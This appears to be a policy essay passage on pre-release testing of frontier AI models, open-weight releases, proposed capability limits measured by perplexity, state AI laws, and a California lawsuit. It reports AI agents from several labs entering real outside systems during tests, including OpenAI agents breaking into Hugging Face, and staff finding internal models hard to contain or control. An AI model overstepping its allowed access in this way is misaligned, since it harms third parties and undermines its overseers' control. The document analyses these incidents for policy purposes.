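A framework depends on the quality of its tests, and some testers have had very little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups days instead of months to test its newest models. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. Someone who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months, and that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

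OpenAI replied that it had automated many tests and struck a good balance between speed and care. Automation helps with questions that a computer can grade, because a company can run thousands of them overnight. It helps less when specialists need weeks to learn how to get the most out of a model, or when volunteers have to do real laboratory work. More computers don't shorten that work, so a one-week test will miss a fault that takes two months to find.

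Testing time before release has fallen unevenly. OpenAI had already squeezed tests of GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024, according to the Washington Post. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to o3 for about three weeks before its release and to GPT-5 for about four. The six months for GPT-4 may also overstate how long testing used to take, since OpenAI spent part of that time preparing its computer systems.

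Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published the model's safety report weeks later. Google may have done the tests before the release, but outsiders couldn't check them until people were already using the model.

### Where repair comes too late

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so Moonshot tried to limit the harm before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on the hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, and then published the weights on 4 November 2026.

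This precaution was probably harder to undo than a refusal trained in afterwards, because someone would have to teach the model what it had missed. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still completed the other 81%, and an attacker can usually try again after a failure. Moonshot reduced a dangerous ability before release but did not show that what remained was safe.

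Testing can also cause harm. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real outside systems during tests, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) and statements by the other two companies. Delaying release would not have prevented this harm, because it happened during testing.

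Keeping a dangerous model inside the company may not be enough to make it safe. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

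Axios did not count how many employees hold this view, and staff who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. If the report is right, though, some people at OpenAI now doubt that mistakes do only limited harm. They are asking for evidence of safety before release, and some want it before further training.

### Limits, laws and a lawsuit

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) gives their suggested yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

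perplexity = e^(average loss)

The loss is the same one Google used to predict clicks, calculated with natural logarithms. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. In 2019 GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 on a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and OpenAI estimated that people would score roughly 1 to 2.

The proposal calls for evidence beforehand, but its measure, perplexity, is an average over all the test text, so it can hide a large change in a small part of that text. If one word in a billion concerns a particular weapon, and a new model predicts those words perfectly where its predecessor gave them a one-in-a-million chance, perplexity falls by only about one part in 70 million. A defender could reply that the limit is meant to slow the growth of general ability, and that dangerous skills tend to rise with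 general ability.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. His criticism concerns the measure, so the two companies could still agree to require evidence before each step.

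State laws so far require disclosure more than proof of safety. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An annual audit may come months after a release, so it is a better check on a company's general practices than on a particular model.

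California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over one of the test incidents, in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". A lawsuit can only come after the harm, but a large enough penalty would give every laboratory a reason to spend more on prevention.

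| Measure | Does it require proof of safety beforehand? | Does it speed up repair? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Yes, at each limit, if the laboratories agree | No |
| California's SB 53 | No, only published plans and assessments | Somewhat, through reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, only published plans | Somewhat, through reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's audits | No, the audits are annual | Only if auditors find a fault |
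| California's lawsuit | No, but it may encourage caution | No |

California's legislature went further in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the final law omits it.

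Newsom's objection would be sound for a click model, which performs one task in one setting. But a developer that releases a general-purpose model can't know which settings people will use it in, and if the weights are public, the developer can't stop people from using it in dangerous ones.
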